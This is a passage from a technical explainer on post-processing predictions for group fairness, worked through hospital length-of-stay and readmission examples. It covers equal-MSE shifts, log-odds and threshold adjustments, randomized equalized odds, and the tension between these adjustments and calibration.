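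The hospital's overall MSE rises from 5.5 to 9. The increase is smaller if the hospital tolerates some gap between the groups' MSEs, and Nabi and colleagues extend their method to this case. The extended method leaves the original predictor unchanged if its gap is already within the tolerance, and otherwise adjusts it until the gap just meets the limit. With a tolerance of 2, group 1's MSE rises only to 7, and the overall MSE is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.6. Each point of tolerated gap lowers the overall MSE by 0.7, the size of the multiplier.

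### Many solutions

Group 1's new prediction is $\mu(x,1) + s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the shift for patients with features $x$. Group 1's MSE is its noise floor plus its model error, so it becomes $4 + E[s(X)^2 \mid A=1]$. Any shift whose square averages 5 over group 1 is therefore a solution, and all of these shifts give the same overall MSE.

Nabi and colleagues explain why at the end of their supplement. For each patient, the derivative of the constraint is the derivative of the overall MSE multiplied by $C_a$, which is the same for everyone in group 1. The gap and the overall MSE depend on group 1's predictions only through $\text{MSE}_1$, so all sets of group 1 predictions that keep $\text{MSE}_1$ at 9 satisfy the optimization equally well.

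Most of the constraints in the paper do pick out a single predictor. One of them requires that changing a patient's group while keeping the features fixed makes no difference to the prediction on average over all patients. Its derivative is $(2a-1)/\pi_a(x)$, which doesn't vanish at $\mu$, and the solution is

$$f(x,a) = \mu(x,a) - \lambda\,\frac{2a-1}{2\,\pi_a(x)}$$

with exactly one value of $\lambda$ that works. Suppose that group 0 stayed a day longer than group 1 after the same type of admission. The formula would add 0.36 days to group 1's emergency predictions and 0.17 to its planned ones, and take 0.24 days off group 0's emergency predictions and 1.05 off its planned ones. Group 0's planned admissions move most because they are rare (9% of all patients), so large changes to their predictions cost little in overall MSE. Both groups share the adjustment, unlike under equal MSE.

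A predictor that satisfies an equal-risk constraint does not always have locally minimal risk, although the supplement concludes that it does. For example, predicting 7.5 days for everyone satisfies the constraint with an overall MSE of 32.25, but moving both groups' predictions slightly towards their conditional means can lower the two MSEs by the same amount. The ties occur only among predictors that already give group 0 its best predictions.

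### The published shift

To get an explicit formula, Nabi and colleagues choose one solution out of the many. They match the noise separately at each value of the features, which gives group 1 the prediction

$$f(x,1) = \mu(x,1) + \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_0}\,\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_1(x)}\,\sigma^2(x,0) - \sigma^2(x,1)}$$

The factor in front of $\sigma^2(x,0)$ compares how common the features $x$ are in the two groups. By Bayes' rule, $\pi_a(x)$ is $p_a$ times the frequency of $x$ in group $a$, divided by the frequency of $x$ among all patients. In the ratio, the overall frequency and the group shares cancel:

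$$w(x) = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\,\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_1(x)} = \frac{P(X = x \mid A = 0)}{P(X = x \mid A = 1)}$$

For emergencies, $w$ is 70% divided by 20%, or 3.5. For planned admissions it is 30% divided by 80%, or 0.375.

The factor is necessary because the shift applies to group 1's patients but has to reproduce group 0's noise floor, which is averaged over a different mix of patients. The weights make group 1's mix match group 0's, as in the reweighting check that Pfohl and colleagues suggest, so the first term under the root averages 9 over group 1. The whole expression under the root therefore averages 9 − 4 = 5, which is the increase in MSE needed to equalize the groups' MSEs.

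### Where the root fails

The average is right, but the formula needs a real square root for every patient. For the hospital's emergencies, the expression under the root is 3.5 × 12 − 12 = 30, which gives a shift of 5.5 days. For planned admissions it is 0.375 × 2 − 2 = −1.25, which has no real square root. Planned admissions are 80% of group 1, so the formula gives no adjusted prediction for most of that group.

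The failure can occur even when the groups have the same mix of patients. Suppose there are only two feature values, each equally common in both groups, so that $w = 1$ throughout.

| | First value | Second value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in group 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Variance in group 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Under the root | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| With the negative term set to zero | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

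Group 1's MSE needs to rise by 2, from 4 to 6. A programmer will probably replace the −3 with zero so that the code runs. The squared shift then averages 3.5, which raises group 1's MSE to 7.5. Group 1's MSE, which was 2 below group 2's, is now 1.5 above it.

Setting negative terms to zero always overshoots the target MSE, because it removes only the terms that were lowering the average. In the hospital example, it gives group 1 an MSE of 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 instead of 9, and changes only the predictions for emergencies, which rise from 12 days to 17.5.

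The formula always fails somewhere for one common kind of gap. Suppose the variance depends only on the features, as in the hospital, so group 0 has a higher floor only because more of its patients are hard to predict. The expression under the root is then $(w(x) - 1)\,\sigma^2(x)$. The average of $w$ over group 1 is at most 1 (exactly 1 if every kind of patient in group 0 also occurs in group 1). Because there is a gap, the groups must have different mixes of patients, so $w$ can't equal 1 everywhere and must be below 1 somewhere. The expression is negative wherever $w$ is below 1 and the outcome varies.

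Large values of $w$ cause a different problem by making the shifts large. If a type of admission makes up 10% of group 0 but only 0.1% of group 1, $w$ is 100. With a variance of 9 in group 0 and 4 in group 1, the method would add $\sqrt{896}$, or about 30 days, to the predictions for the few group 1 patients of this type.

The April 2024 supplement doesn't discuss negative terms, and none of the paper's simulations tests the equal-MSE formula. The formula works when group 0's weighted variance is at least as high as group 1's at every feature value. If the groups have the same mix of patients and the variance is 9 throughout group 0 and 4 throughout group 1, the root is $\sqrt{5}$ for everyone, so the analyst adds the same number to every prediction. Getting that number still involves the hard problem of estimating two variance functions and a propensity.

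### A constant shift

That number works in the other cases too. Since only the average of the squared shift matters, the hospital can add the same $c$ to every group 1 prediction, with

$$c = \sqrt{\text{MSE}_0 - \text{MSE}_1} = \sqrt{9 - 4} \approx 2.24 \text{ days}$$

In group 1, the prediction is now 4.24 days for planned admissions and 14.24 days for emergencies. The group's MSE is 4 + 5 = 9. In the example with two feature values, the shift is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and group 1's MSE is exactly 6.

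This solution isn't in the supplement, but it is one of the infinitely many solutions that Nabi and colleagues mention. By the short proof, it has the same overall MSE as the others. The expression under the square root can't be negative, because group 0 is defined as the group with the larger error.

The constant shift also keeps the largest change to any prediction as small as possible. If the squared shifts average 5, at least one is 5 or more, so some prediction must move by at least 2.24 days, and a constant shift moves every prediction by exactly that much. A hospital might prefer to change fewer predictions. Adding 5 days to the predictions for group 1's emergencies and nothing to those for its planned admissions also gives an MSE of 9, because the squared shifts still average 5 (0.2 × 25). The average change is then one day instead of 2.24, but the changes are all made to a fifth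 of the group.

Another solution is to pull group 1's predictions towards their average of 4 days. These predictions have a variance of 16, so moving each one a fraction $k$ of the way to 4 adds $16k^2$ to the MSE, and $k$ = 0.56 adds 5. The prediction would become 7.5 days for emergencies and 3.1 for planned admissions. The predictions would still be right on average, but they would carry less information about who will stay long. Information withholding has a similar effect by replacing a random fraction of predictions with the average.

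None of these adjustments gives the two groups the same predictions. After the constant shift, predictions average 9 days in group 0 and 6.24 in group 1. Much of the literature on post-processing for regression is about demographic parity, which *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) defines as the same distribution of predictions in every group. An analyst using a tool for "fair regression" should check whether it enforces demographic parity or equal squared error.

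*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) adjusts outputs group by group and assumes that group membership is available when the model is in use. The constant shift also requires this information, because the hospital has to know whose predictions to shift.

### When the model is imperfect

Real predictions don't equal $\mu$, and the constant shift doesn't need them to. Let $b = E[f - Y \mid A=1]$ be the average over-prediction in group 1 (the mean residual with its sign reversed), and let $G = \text{MSE}_0 - \text{MSE}_1$ be the gap. Adding $c$ to group 1's predictions changes its MSE to

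$$E[(f + c - Y)^2 \mid A=1] = \text{MSE}_1 + 2bc + c^2$$

Setting this equal to $\text{MSE}_0$ gives

$$c^2 + 2bc = G, \qquad c = -b \pm \sqrt{b^2 + G}$$

This comes from expanding a square and isn't in the supplement. It uses three averages that the hospital already computed when it measured the gap (the two MSEs and group 1's mean residual), and it doesn't require propensities or a model of the variances.

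Suppose group 1's predictions are half a day too long on average and the gap is 5. The solutions are $c$ = 1.79 and $c$ = −2.79. If the hospital ignored the offset and added 2.24, group 1's MSE would rise by 2 × 0.5 × 2.24 + 5 = 7.24, over 2 points more than needed. Recentring the predictions makes $b$ zero, so $c$ is again $\pm\sqrt{G}$. For the repaired model with MSEs of 6 and 4, the shift is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41 days.

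The published formula can leave such a gap unchanged because it equalizes noise floors. Suppose both groups have a floor of 4, with the same variance at every feature value and the same mix of patients, and group 0's other 5 points are model error. With the true variances, the expression under the root is zero for everyone, so the formula changes no predictions and the gap of 5 remains. The constant shift would close the gap because it is based on the model's actual errors, but in this case the hospital should try to repair the model first.

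### Which way to shift

Squared error treats a prediction that is two days too long the same as one that is two days too short, so the shift can be positive or negative. The published formula uses the positive root, but the negative root satisfies the same equation. The hospital could also flip a coin for each patient to decide whether to add or subtract 2.24 days. Because the coin flip is independent of the original error, this rule also gives an MSE of 9.

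| Rule for group 1 | MSE | Planned (expected stay 2 days) | Emergency (expected stay 12 days) | Predicted total for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 4 | 2 | 12 | 400 days |
| Add 2.24 | 9 | 4.24 | 14.24 | 624 days |
| Subtract 2.24 | 9 | −0.24 | 9.76 | 176 days |
| Add or subtract at random | 9 | 4.24 or −0.24 | 14.24 or 9.76 | about 400 days |

Subtracting is impossible for planned admissions because the predicted stay would be negative. If the hospital replaces the negative predictions with zero, their squared shift is 4 instead of 5 and group 1's MSE is 8.2, so the errors are no longer equal. Even where the predictions stay positive, ones that are too short would lead the hospital to schedule home care before the patient leaves and promise beds that aren't free yet.

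Adding to a prediction is safer for an individual patient than subtracting from it, but for every 100 patients in group 1, the hospital would overestimate the bed-days it needs by 224. It might turn away planned admissions that it had room for, possibly from both groups. It would also book group 1's home care more than two days late on average, which could keep patients in hospital until the care starts.

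Choosing each shift's sign at random would best serve a bed manager who adds up predictions, because the shifts mostly cancel. For 100 patients, their total is typically within about 22 days of zero. But two patients with the same chart could get predictions four and a half days apart, with no medical reason for the difference. About half of the planned admissions would also get an impossible prediction.

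A fixed shift is also easy to undo. A nurse who knows about the extra 2.24 days can subtract them to recover the original prediction, which restores the error gap in the predictions staff use. A routine recalibration would do the same unintentionally, because recentring removes average error. If the hospital adopts a constant shift, it has to record the shift as deliberate and apply it after any recalibration. It should also choose the sign based on which mistake does less harm to patients in group 1, since the equal-MSE requirement doesn't determine the sign.

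## Shifting probabilities and thresholds to equalize error among true cases

The hospital has a second model, which predicts the probability that a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. Nurses phone the patients with high probabilities. A patient who gets a low probability and then returns misses out on a call that might have helped, so the hospital may care most about equal error across groups among the patients who do return, the true cases ($Y = 1$).

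Suppose the model gives three different probabilities in each group, and all of them are correct. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

| Group | Predicted probability | Patients | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 100 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 100 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 500 | 80 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 75 | 60 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 25 | 15 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 200 | 25 |

The average log loss among cases is 1.02 in group 1 and 0.73 in group 0, so this time group 1 has the larger error. The model gives most of group 0's cases a high probability, but it gives 80 of group 1's 200 cases a probability of 0.16.

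Let $q_a$ be the fraction of all 1,000 patients who belong to group $a$ and return. Here $q_1 = 0.20$ and $q_0 = 0.10$. The return rates within the groups are 29% for group 1 and 33% for group 0.

### Giving cases different weights

The penalized-risk method from the last section works here too. The quantity to minimize is the overall log loss plus $\lambda$ times the gap, where the gap is group 1's average log loss among cases minus group 0's. As with MSE, the gap is an average over everybody with different weights, here $1/q_1$ for group 1's cases and $-1/q_0$ for group 0's. The penalty therefore changes how much each case counts in the total. Patients who don't return keep a weight of 1, and cases in group $a$ get a weight of

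$$m_a = 1 + \frac{\lambda(2a-1)}{q_a}$$

Since the outcome is now 0 or 1, the conditional mean $\mu(x,a)$ is the true probability of returning. Among patients with features $x$ in group $a$, a fraction $\mu$ return and the rest don't, so a prediction of $f$ contributes an average penalized loss of

$$-m_a\,\mu \ln f - (1-\mu)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $m_a\mu/f = (1-\mu)/(1-f)$, or

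$$\frac{f}{1-f} = m_a\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The best prediction multiplies the odds (the probability divided by one minus it) by $m_a$. On the log-odds scale, this adds $\ln m_a$ to every prediction in the group. Nabi and colleagues print the result solved for the probability itself:

$$f(x,a) = \mu(x,a)\,\frac{1 + \lambda C_a}{1 + \lambda C_a\,\mu(x,a)}, \qquad C_a = \frac{2a-1}{q_a}$$

This is the same formula, but the odds version is easier to use because it has one number per group.

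With $\lambda = 0.05$, the multiplier is 1 + 0.05/0.20 = 1.25 for group 1 and 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for group 0. Of 100 patients with a probability of 0.40, 40 return and 60 don't. In group 1, each patient who returns counts 1.25 times, which gives 50 against 60 and a new probability of 50/110, or 0.45. In group 0, each counts half, which gives 20 against 60 and a new probability of 20/80, or 0.25. The log-odds rise by 0.22 in group 1 and fall by 0.69 in group 0, whatever the original score was, so patients within a group stay in the same order.

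### How far each group moves

Multiplying each weight by the share of patients it applies to shows what $\lambda$ does. Group 1's cases have a total weight of 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.25, and group 0's have 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The sum is still 0.30, but the penalty has moved 0.05 from group 0's cases to group 1's, which is a quarter of group 1's original weight and half of group 0's. The group with fewer cases therefore moves further, whatever its overall size. A large group in which few people return can move more than a small group in which many do.

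This also limits $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.10$, group 0's cases would have no weight left, and the best prediction for everyone in that group would be zero. Group 1 reaches the same point at $\lambda = -0.20$. In general

$$-q_1 < \lambda < q_0$$

Nabi and colleagues give the same limits, which they get by requiring the formula to return valid probabilities.

Exactly one value of $\lambda$ in this range makes the gap zero. As $\lambda$ rises, the predictions in group 1 increase and the log loss on its cases falls, while the opposite happens in group 0. Near the lower limit, group 1's predictions approach zero and the loss on its cases grows without bound. The same happens to group 0 near the upper limit, so the gap crosses zero exactly once. The resulting predictor has the lowest overall log loss of any predictor with a gap of zero, because it minimizes the penalized objective, which equals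 the overall log loss when the gap is zero.

In the hospital, $\lambda = 0.05$ overcorrects, bringing the cases' log loss to 0.90 in group 1 and 1.05 in group 0. At $\lambda \approx 0.037$, both are 0.93, and the overall log loss has risen from 0.475 to 0.480.

### Why both groups move

Equalizing MSE moved only group 1's predictions because the constraint used the same loss as the objective. The penalty so changed the weight on a group's whole loss, which doesn't change that group's best predictions unless the weight falls to zero.

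Here the penalty changes the weight of cases relative to other patients in the same group, so any nonzero $\lambda$ changes the best prediction in both groups.

Shifting both groups' predictions also adds less to the overall log loss than shifting only one group's. For a patient whose true probability is 0.40, adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the expected log loss by about 0.0012, but if the patient turns out to be a case, the loss is lower by about 0.06. The increase in expected loss grows with the square of the shift, while the change in loss among true cases grows roughly in proportion to it, so two moderate shifts are better than one large one. Closing the hospital's gap by lowering only group 0's predictions would add 0.008 to the overall log loss, raising only group 1's would add 0.020, and shifting both by smaller amounts would add 0.006.

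Unlike equalizing MSE, which doesn't improve predictions for the worse-off group, this adjustment does improve them for group 1's cases. But it also raises the probabilities for group 1 patients who don't return, which makes their predictions worse. Group 1's log loss over all its patients rises slightly, from 0.493 to 0.495, and group 0's rises from 0.432 to 0.446.

If the hospital instead equalized log loss over all patients, one group would again keep its original predictions, as Nabi and colleagues find in their supplement. In the example, group 1 would keep its predictions, with a log loss of 0.493, and the hospital would have to worsen group 0's predictions until their log loss was also 0.493. Choosing which errors to compare therefore means choosing whose predictions to adjust, as well as what counts as fair.

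### From probabilities to decisions

The nurses need a list of patients to phone. If an unnecessary call and a missed case are equally bad, the best rule is the one that makes the fewest mistakes, which flags every patient whose probability is above 0.5. In the hospital, this rule flags 37.5% of group 1's cases and 75% of group 0's, far from the equal true positive rates that equal opportunity requires.

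To find the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity, penalize the difference between the groups' miss rates, where a group's miss rate is the fraction of its cases that the rule doesn't flag. The algebra is the same as before. A missed case in group $a$ gets the weight $m_a$, and an unnecessary call keeps a weight of 1. For a patient with probability $\mu$, not flagging has an expected cost of $m_a\mu$ and flagging has an expected cost of $1-\mu$. The rule should flag the patient if $m_a\mu > 1-\mu$, which means

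$$\mu(x,a) > \frac{1}{1+m_a} = \frac{q_a}{2q_a + \lambda(2a-1)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the thresholds are 1/2.25 = 0.44 for group 1 and 1/1.5 = 0.67 for group 0. Shifting the log-odds by $\ln m_a$ and then flagging everyone whose adjusted probability is above 0.5 selects the same people. A hospital can therefore adjust the scores and use one threshold, or leave the scores unchanged and use a separate threshold for each group.

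The table compares these thresholds with other ways of reaching equal true positive rates. The methods in the last two rows require picking at random among patients with the same score.

| Rule | Group 1's cases flagged | Group 0's cases flagged | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both groups | 37.5% | 75% | 200 |
| 0.44 in group 1, 0.67 in group 0 | 60% | 60% | 215 |
| Flag fewer in group 0 only | 37.5% | 37.5% | 222 |
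| Flag more in group 1 only | 75% | 75% | 338 |

The second row changes the decision for two sets of patients. Dropping group 0's 25 patients at 0.60 avoids 10 unnecessary calls but misses 15 cases, which adds 5 mistakes and closes 15 points of the gap. Adding group 1's 100 patients at 0.45 finds 45 cases but makes 55 unnecessary calls, which adds 10 mistakes and closes the other 22.5 points. No other changes close as much of the gap per added mistake. Raising group 1's rate to 75% adds so many mistakes because the remaining cases are among patients at 0.16, where five out of six calls are unnecessary.

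Equal log loss among cases and equal opportunity lead to shifts from the same family, but usually with different values of $\lambda$. In the hospital, any $\lambda$ between about 0.044 and 0.075 equalizes the true positive rates, but the value that equalized log loss was 0.037. With that value, if the nurses flagged everyone whose adjusted probability was above 0.5, they would reach 37.5% of group 1's cases and 60% of group 0's. Nabi and colleagues call their constraint "similar to yet distinct from" equal opportunity, and the difference matters when the output will be thresholded. A hospital that wants equal true positive rates should choose $\lambda$ based on those rates.

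### The threshold theorems

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, prove that thresholds of this kind are optimal among all possible decision rules, for several fairness criteria. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extend the results, and this later paper largely replaces the first. Its threshold for equal opportunity, in the notation used here, is

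$$\frac{q_a}{2q_a - (2a-1)t}$$

With $t = -\lambda$, this is the threshold above.

Parts of the result were already known. According to the 2024 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that the best fair rules use a separate threshold for each group, but did not say what the thresholds were. Exact formulas for perfect equality followed in 2019 and 2021. Zeng and his coauthors added formulas for any tolerated gap, and one proof that covers many criteria. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test with a given false alarm rate. Both problems set a limit, on false alarms in the lemma and on the gap between groups in the fairness problem. The solution to both is to rank the options by how much they gain relative to how much of the limit they use, and choose those above a single cutoff. The hospital's calculation of gap closed per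 mistake is a small version of this method.

The 2024 paper also proves that the trade-off between errors and the remaining gap is convex, so closing each further point of the gap adds at least as many errors as closing the one before. In the hospital, closing the first 15 points adds a third of an error per point, and closing the next 22.5 adds 0.44 per point. This is a reason to consider tolerating a small gap, since closing the last few points adds the most errors per point.

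The theorems also apply when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, the starting threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the group thresholds move away from 0.2. For a nurse's phone call, this is probably more realistic than treating both mistakes as equally bad.

The method trains a model once and then searches for the single number $t$. The 2022 report tests it on simulated data and three standard datasets. In a simulation where 70% of people belonged to one group, the best possible rule was 78.1% accurate when true positive rates had to be exactly equal and 78.7% accurate when they could differ by up to 12 points. On census income data, the fitted rule was 84.9% accurate and left an average gap of 1 point between men and women. Computing a full trade-off curve with 50 tolerance levels took 67 seconds. Two methods that build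 fairness into training took 1,415 and 2,279 seconds for ten settings because they had to retrain the model for each one.

The 2022 report's term "overall accuracy equality" could mislead a practitioner, because it refers to equalizing the sum of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the fraction of non-cases that the rule leaves unflagged). This sum gives cases and non-cases equal importance however rare cases are, so it doesn't measure the overall error rate. A penalty based on the actual overall error rate gives both kinds of mistake in a group the same weight. The weight cancels when the two are compared, so the best threshold stays at 0.5 until a group's weight reaches zero. As with MSE, only one group's decisions change. At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital's error rates are 21% in group 1 and 17% in group 0, so equalizing them would mean deliberately making more mistakes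 in group 0.

More recent papers build on these thresholds. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) studies the extra error from estimating them. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites them on the log-odds scale, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses them to estimate the best trade-off any classifier could achieve.

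### How demographic parity differs

For demographic parity, which compares only the shares flagged, the threshold in the 2022 report is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2a-1)\,t}{2p_a}$$

(One display in the 2024 paper omits the 2 in the denominator, though other lines of the same result include it.)

Demographic parity uses the group share $p_a$ in place of the share of cases $q_a$. Under this criterion, flagging any patient in group 1 raises that group's flagged share by the same amount, however likely the patient is to return. Under equal opportunity, flagging a patient helps only if the patient is a case, so a patient with a probability of 0.45 contributes, on average, almost three times as much as one at 0.16. With $t = -0.05$, the demographic parity thresholds are 0.46 for group 1 and 0.58 for group 0, compared with 0.44 and 0.67 for equal opportunity. Both groups' thresholds move under either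 criterion. Under demographic parity, the smaller group's threshold moves more because, according to the 2022 report, a small shift in the larger group preserves more accuracy.

The difference is larger when the output is a probability. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, look for the predictions with the lowest log loss when the groups' average predicted probabilities have to match, which is a form of demographic parity. If $k$ is the multiplier for a patient, the adjusted probability is

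$$f = \frac{1 + k - \sqrt{(1+k)^2 - 4k\mu}}{2k}$$

Nabi and colleagues derive the same quadratic equation for their constraint on average predictions. This adjustment shifts log-odds by an amount that depends on the original probability, whereas the adjustment for equal log loss among cases shifts them by a constant. With $k = 0.5$, a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.07, 0.40 becomes 0.30 and 0.90 becomes 0.83. The log-odds fall by 0.42, 0.46 and 0.62, respectively. Wei and colleagues note that patients with the same multiplier keep their order.

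One version of equalized odds matches the average predicted probability across groups among cases, and separately among non-cases. Among cases, this is similar to equalizing log loss, but log loss penalizes very low predictions far more heavily. Two cases both predicted at 0.5 have the same average probability as two predicted at 0.9 and 0.1, but the average log loss is 0.69 for the first pair and 1.20 for the second. A hospital that worries mostly about cases to which its model gives a very low risk should therefore prefer to equalize log loss.

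### What happens to calibration

The hospital's original probabilities were calibrated, and any shift in log-odds makes them miscalibrated. With $\lambda = 0.037$, the shift raises a probability of 0.45 in group 1 to 0.49 and lowers a probability of 0.60 in group 0 to 0.49. A nurse sees the same number for both sets of patients, although 45% of the first set and 60% of the second will return.

The adjusted probabilities also give the wrong totals. They imply about 219 returning patients in group 1, which has 200, and 83 in group 0, which has 100. Group 0 has the higher return rate (33% against 29%) but the lower average adjusted probability (28% against 31%), so anyone who used these probabilities to divide a follow-up budget would give group 0 too little. In general, calibration conflicts with equal error rates whenever the groups' outcome rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

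If the hospital uses the probabilities only to produce a list of patients to phone, it can avoid most of this by leaving the probabilities unchanged and using two thresholds. The list is the same, and a displayed 0.60 still means 60%. This is the better option if doctors or patients read the probabilities. Changing the thresholds can't equalize log loss among cases, though, because log loss is calculated from the probabilities themselves.

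Using a separate threshold for each group changes how likely a flagged patient is to return. At a single threshold of 0.5, 75% of flagged patients in each group return. With thresholds of 0.44 and 0.67, 60% return in group 1 and 80% in group 0. The match at 0.5 was a coincidence of these numbers. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that applying a threshold to even perfectly calibrated scores generally produces flags that mean different things in different groups. They provide a different post-processing method that gives flags the same meaning in every group.

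The results above also assume that the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, shifting the log-odds can still equalize log loss among cases, since the gap still crosses zero exactly once as $\lambda$ changes. But the result may no longer have the lowest overall loss, and the shift may hide a fault that the hospital could fix. Suppose the model's odds for group 1 are all a fifth too low. Multiplying them by 1.25 restores the true probabilities, which improves group 1's predictions without making group 0's worse. The hospital should therefore calibrate each group's scores first, just as it recentred the predicted stays, and then measure the remaining gap. As with the constant shift in days, it has to apply any deliberate shift after recalibrating.

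## Randomizing outputs to equalize error rates

Setting a threshold for each group requires a score, but some models give only a yes or a no. Even with a score, one threshold per group usually can't equalize both the true and false positive rates, because moving the threshold changes both. Hardt and colleagues solve both problems by changing some decisions at random. A hospital can fit their method to a yes-or-no model using only the number of patients in each combination of group, actual outcome and decision.

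### The error rates a group can reach

Suppose a vendor's model flags patients who are likely to return within 30 days, without giving probabilities. Among patients who do return, it flags 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 0. It also flags 20% of the patients who don't return in each group. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same across groups.

The hospital can't see why the model flagged anyone, so it can choose only two numbers for each group: the probability $k$ of keeping a flag, and the probability $t$ of flagging a patient whom the model left unflagged. The group's new rates are

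$$\text{TPR}' = k\,\text{TPR} + t\,(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad \text{FPR}' = k\,\text{FPR} + t\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

Setting $k$ and $t$ to 0 or 1 gives four rules: keep every decision, reverse every decision, flag nobody, or flag everybody. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, these rules are the corners of a four-sided region, and every other choice of $k$ and $t$ gives a point inside it. Each group has its own region, and the two groups can have equal rates at any point where the regions overlap.

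To choose among those points, the hospital assigns a penalty to each missed case and each unnecessary call, then minimizes the total. The total penalty and the two equalities are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program that a spreadsheet can solve. The lowest total is always at a corner of the overlap.

In this example, group 1's region contains all of group 0's. Suppose the cheapest corner is the one where group 0 keeps its original decisions. Group 1 then has to match rates of 0.6 and 0.2:

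$$0.8k + 0.2t = 0.6, \qquad 0.2k + 0.8t = 0.2$$

The solution is $k$ = 0.733 and $t$ = 0.067. The table shows the effect if group 1 has 300 patients who return and 300 who don't.

| Group 1 | Flagged, will return | Flagged, won't return |
|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 240 | 60 |
| Flags kept (73.3%) | 176 | 44 |
| New flags (6.7% of the unflagged) | 4 | 16 |
| Final flags | 180 | 60 |

To satisfy equal opportunity, the hospital would only need to remove flags from group 1. Keeping 75% of them lowers the group's true positive rate to 60%, but it also lowers its false positive rate to 15%, which is better than group 0's. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates too, so the hospital removes a few more flags and adds 20 new ones. None of these changes benefits anyone in group 0, and 16 of the new flags go to patients who won't return.

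The best corner depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. If both mistakes are equally bad and fewer than a quarter of all patients return, the program flags nobody. If a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, this happens only when fewer than about 8% return. A hospital that enters unrealistic weights can therefore get exactly equal error rates because the program flags nobody.

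Sometimes both groups' decisions have to change. Suppose the model flags only 10% of group 0's non-cases instead of 20%. Neither group can then reach the other's original rates, and the upper boundaries of their two regions cross at a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. Group 1 reaches these rates by keeping 78% of its flags, and group 0 by keeping all of its flags and adding 6% of its unflagged patients.

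### Equal overall error rates

Equalizing the overall error rate takes only one number. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be the groups' error rates, with group 1 the more accurate. Reversing a random fraction $r$ of group 1's decisions turns right ones into wrong ones and wrong ones into right ones, so its error rate becomes $E_1(1-r) + (1-E_1)r$. Setting this equal to $E_0$ gives

$$r = \frac{E_0 - E_1}{1 - 2E_1}$$

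With error rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the fraction is 0.10/0.60, or one sixth. The hospital reverses about 17 decisions for every 100 patients in group 1. About 13 of these were right and 3 were wrong, so the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 30.

Reversing decisions in both directions is simple but needlessly harmful, because some patients who will return lose their call. Suppose the model leaves 60 of the 100 patients unflagged, and 6 of those 60 will return. Flagging 12.5 of the 60 at random adds about 11 unnecessary calls and catches about one more case, which also brings the mistakes to 30 but takes no calls away. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, show that equal accuracy is a linear constraint on the two error rates. A linear program can therefore enforce it, and will find the less harmful solution if its objective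 weights each type of error by its harm.

### When thresholds are enough

A score gives the hospital more rules to choose from. Each threshold gives one pair of false and true positive rates, and the pairs for all thresholds form the group's ROC curve. By randomizing between two thresholds, the hospital can reach any point on the line segment between their points on the curve. It flags everyone above the higher threshold, nobody below the lower one, and patients in between at random.

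Equal opportunity doesn't require randomization if the scores are fine-grained, because each group has a threshold that gives the required true positive rate. With coarse scores like those in the last section, the hospital may have to choose randomly among patients with the same score.

Equalized odds can be satisfied without a lottery only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves always meet at the ends, where the hospital flags nobody or everybody, but those points are useless. They can also coincide entirely, as in an example by Hardt and colleagues. Among people with the same outcome, one group's scores differ from the other's by a constant, so setting the two thresholds apart by that constant gives both groups the same error rates. With more than two groups, a useful common point is unlikely. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove that predictors without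 randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions, but that an informative randomized predictor can do so under mild conditions. Their result also covers numeric outcomes.

In the last section, thresholds of 0.44 and 0.67 flagged 60% of the cases in each group, but they also flagged 16% of the non-cases in group 1 and only 7.5% of those in group 0. To equalize these rates too, the hospital would have to phone 17 more patients in group 0 who won't return, without reaching any more who will.

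Using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would keep compared with choosing the most profitable threshold for each racial group. It would keep 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds, the stricter criterion. An equalized-odds rule has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose scores are least informative. It also needed randomization here, and they used the version that randomized decisions for the fewest people. Jiang and Dobriban similarly choose the target error rates first, then look for the randomized rule that reaches them while changing the fewest decisions.

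For some fairness criteria, randomizing decisions reduces the number of errors. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are to accept everyone or reject everyone, and both are wrong half the time. A randomized rule that satisfies the same criterion is wrong three eighths of the time.

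### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

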